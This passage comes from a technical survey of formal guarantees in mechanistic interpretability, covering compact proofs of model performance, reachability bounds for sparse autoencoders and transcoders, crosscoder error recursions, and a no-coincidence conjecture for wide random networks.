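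Separate results for each layer do not give a guarantee for the whole network. They can be combined only if the region that one block of layers can reach fits inside the box used for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are still too small by about a factor of five. The link between the boxes and language is also empirical, since a paraphrase outside the sample may produce an activation outside the box.

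A dictionary made of the coordinate axes and their negatives would also have a true error of zero everywhere. Ladner and Althoff note that a faithful replacement need not be complete, because it may have no atom for an unsafe feature.

### Compact proofs

A third approach grades explanations by the proofs they yield. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it performs well without running it on every input. The proof should be short and give a bound close to the network's true performance.

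Each proof consists of a program that computes a lower bound on accuracy from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that this bound is valid for any weights. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. Where the explanation does not specify the network's behaviour, the program assumes the worst case. The bound applies to average accuracy over all inputs, so it has no sampling error.

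They tested this on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP. The networks give a number about 3.4 times more attention than the next smaller one, then copy whatever they attend to. The table shows four of the 102 proof strategies. The last column shows the number of free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions hold.

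| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $10^{14}$ | 0.999 | 1 billion |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | $3 \times 10^7$ | 0.953 | 16,000 |
| Also treat small numbers alike and bound parts separately | $2 \times 10^6$ | 0.702 | 8,000 |
| The same, without the averaging trick | $2 \times 10^6$ | 0.349 | 8,000 |

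Because of how attention averages over a sequence, the network is right on an input if it is right on every simpler sequence built from that input's largest number, its last number and at most one other. Checking only these simpler sequences is therefore enough.

The averaging trick uses understanding of a function to tighten a bound without extra computation. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of $y + (z - y)$, where $y$ is between 0 and 10 and $z$ is between 0 and 1. The true minimum is 0. Minimising the two terms separately gives 0 and −10, because $y$ is 0 in the first and 10 in the second. If the prover knows that the second term depends mostly on $y$, they can average it over $z$ to get $0.5 - y$, then add this average to the first term and subtract it from the second. The terms become $0.5$ and $z - 0.5$, and their minima, 0.5 and −0.5, sum to the true minimum.

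More faithful explanations also gave tighter bounds. Some proofs assume that attention scores depend on a single direction. Among proofs of the same type, the bound was tighter for networks that came closer to meeting this assumption.

Proved bounds give researchers a way to choose between explanations that both look plausible, but they don't rule out a better one. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) recount a case in which two teams explained the same network in incompatible ways. They compare four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and consider compact proofs a promising approach.

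### From a dictionary to a proof

People wrote these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate them from a dictionary instead. A *crosscoder* is an SAE with one code for several layers, which it decodes with a separate dictionary for each. If layer $l$ can stretch differences by at most a factor $K_l$, its reconstruction error $\varepsilon_l$ satisfies

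$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l$$

where $t_l$ measures how far the true layer, applied to one layer's reconstruction, misses the next layer's reconstruction.

Part of $t_l$ comes from interactions between atoms. Suppose two atoms contribute 3 and −2 to one neuron's input. The neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(3-2) = 1$, but treating the atoms separately gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-2) = 3$. The proof keeps only the largest contribution at each neuron and counts the rest as possible error.

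In a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the largest atom supplied only 30% of the total absolute contribution to a neuron on average. A training penalty raised that share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. In one layer, keeping only the largest atom at each neuron retained 63% of the loss recovered by the full reconstruction, compared with 10% without the penalty. The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model.

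### Errors without structure

The recursion shows why bounds for whole models fail. If every layer has $K_l = 2$ and adds an error of 0.1, the bound after 12 layers is about 410. Real errors usually point in different directions and partly cancel, but a proof can use this only if it includes a reason for the cancellation.

Gross and colleagues call this the problem of *compounding structureless errors*. In their networks, the attention scores come from a product of several matrices, and a one-direction approximation of the whole product is very accurate. But approximating each matrix separately and assuming the errors combine as badly as possible gives a bound orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which makes the accuracy guarantee trivial. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors stay small. If so, a long proof does not always mean that the explanation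 is poor.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies how to estimate a network's average output over random inputs directly from its weights. Unlike a worst-case proof, this approach avoids assuming that every error is as large as possible. However, its accuracy guarantee is an average over networks with random weights, so it does not certify the estimate for a particular trained network.

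Another question is whether surprising properties of networks always have short evidence. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes a precise version for random networks with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs. The property is that none of the $2^n$ inputs with entries ±1 makes every output negative. The conjecture is that some fast verifier accepts a short piece of evidence for every network with the property, but accepts no evidence for 99% of random networks. The paper takes no position on whether the conjecture is true.

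The statement as printed seems to need different dimensions. In a random function, each input makes all $n$ outputs negative with probability $2^{-n}$, so the expected number of such inputs is one, and about 37% of random functions have none. The verifier would have to accept evidence for all of these networks, which is far more than 1%. With fewer outputs, the property would be rare and the question would make sense.

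### Which senses of completeness the guarantees reach

| Guarantee | What it bounds | Sense of "complete" |
|---|---|---|
| Risk certificate | The original model's average loss on one distribution, by way of its reconstructions, with high probability | Behaviour, on average |
| Reachability, SAE | Largest coordinate error anywhere in a box, at one layer | Reconstruction |
| Reachability, transcoder | Largest error in one MLP's output anywhere in a box | Behaviour of that MLP |
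| Compact proof | Performance of the network, using an explanation of it | Behaviour |

Even for behaviour, the risk certificate is weaker than a claim that the outputs match, because it bounds only an average loss.

None of these guarantees establishes coverage or uniqueness, because a dictionary made up of the coordinate axes and their negatives satisfies any bound on reconstruction or behaviour alone. Proving uniqueness requires an identifiability theorem, such as the one by Nelson and colleagues, which has been partly checked in Lean. Current SAEs far exceed that theorem's error limit.

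A worst-case bound could in principle support the narrower claim that what the dictionary omits cannot change a particular decision. Suppose an SAE reconstructs the final activation of GPT-2 Small. If the last normalisation step is ignored, the difference between two tokens' logits is a weighted sum of the activation's 768 coordinates, so an error of at most $\delta$ in each coordinate changes the difference by at most $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights average 0.1 in absolute value, the error cannot reverse a lead of 2 logits as long as $\delta$ is below 2/76.8, or about 0.026.
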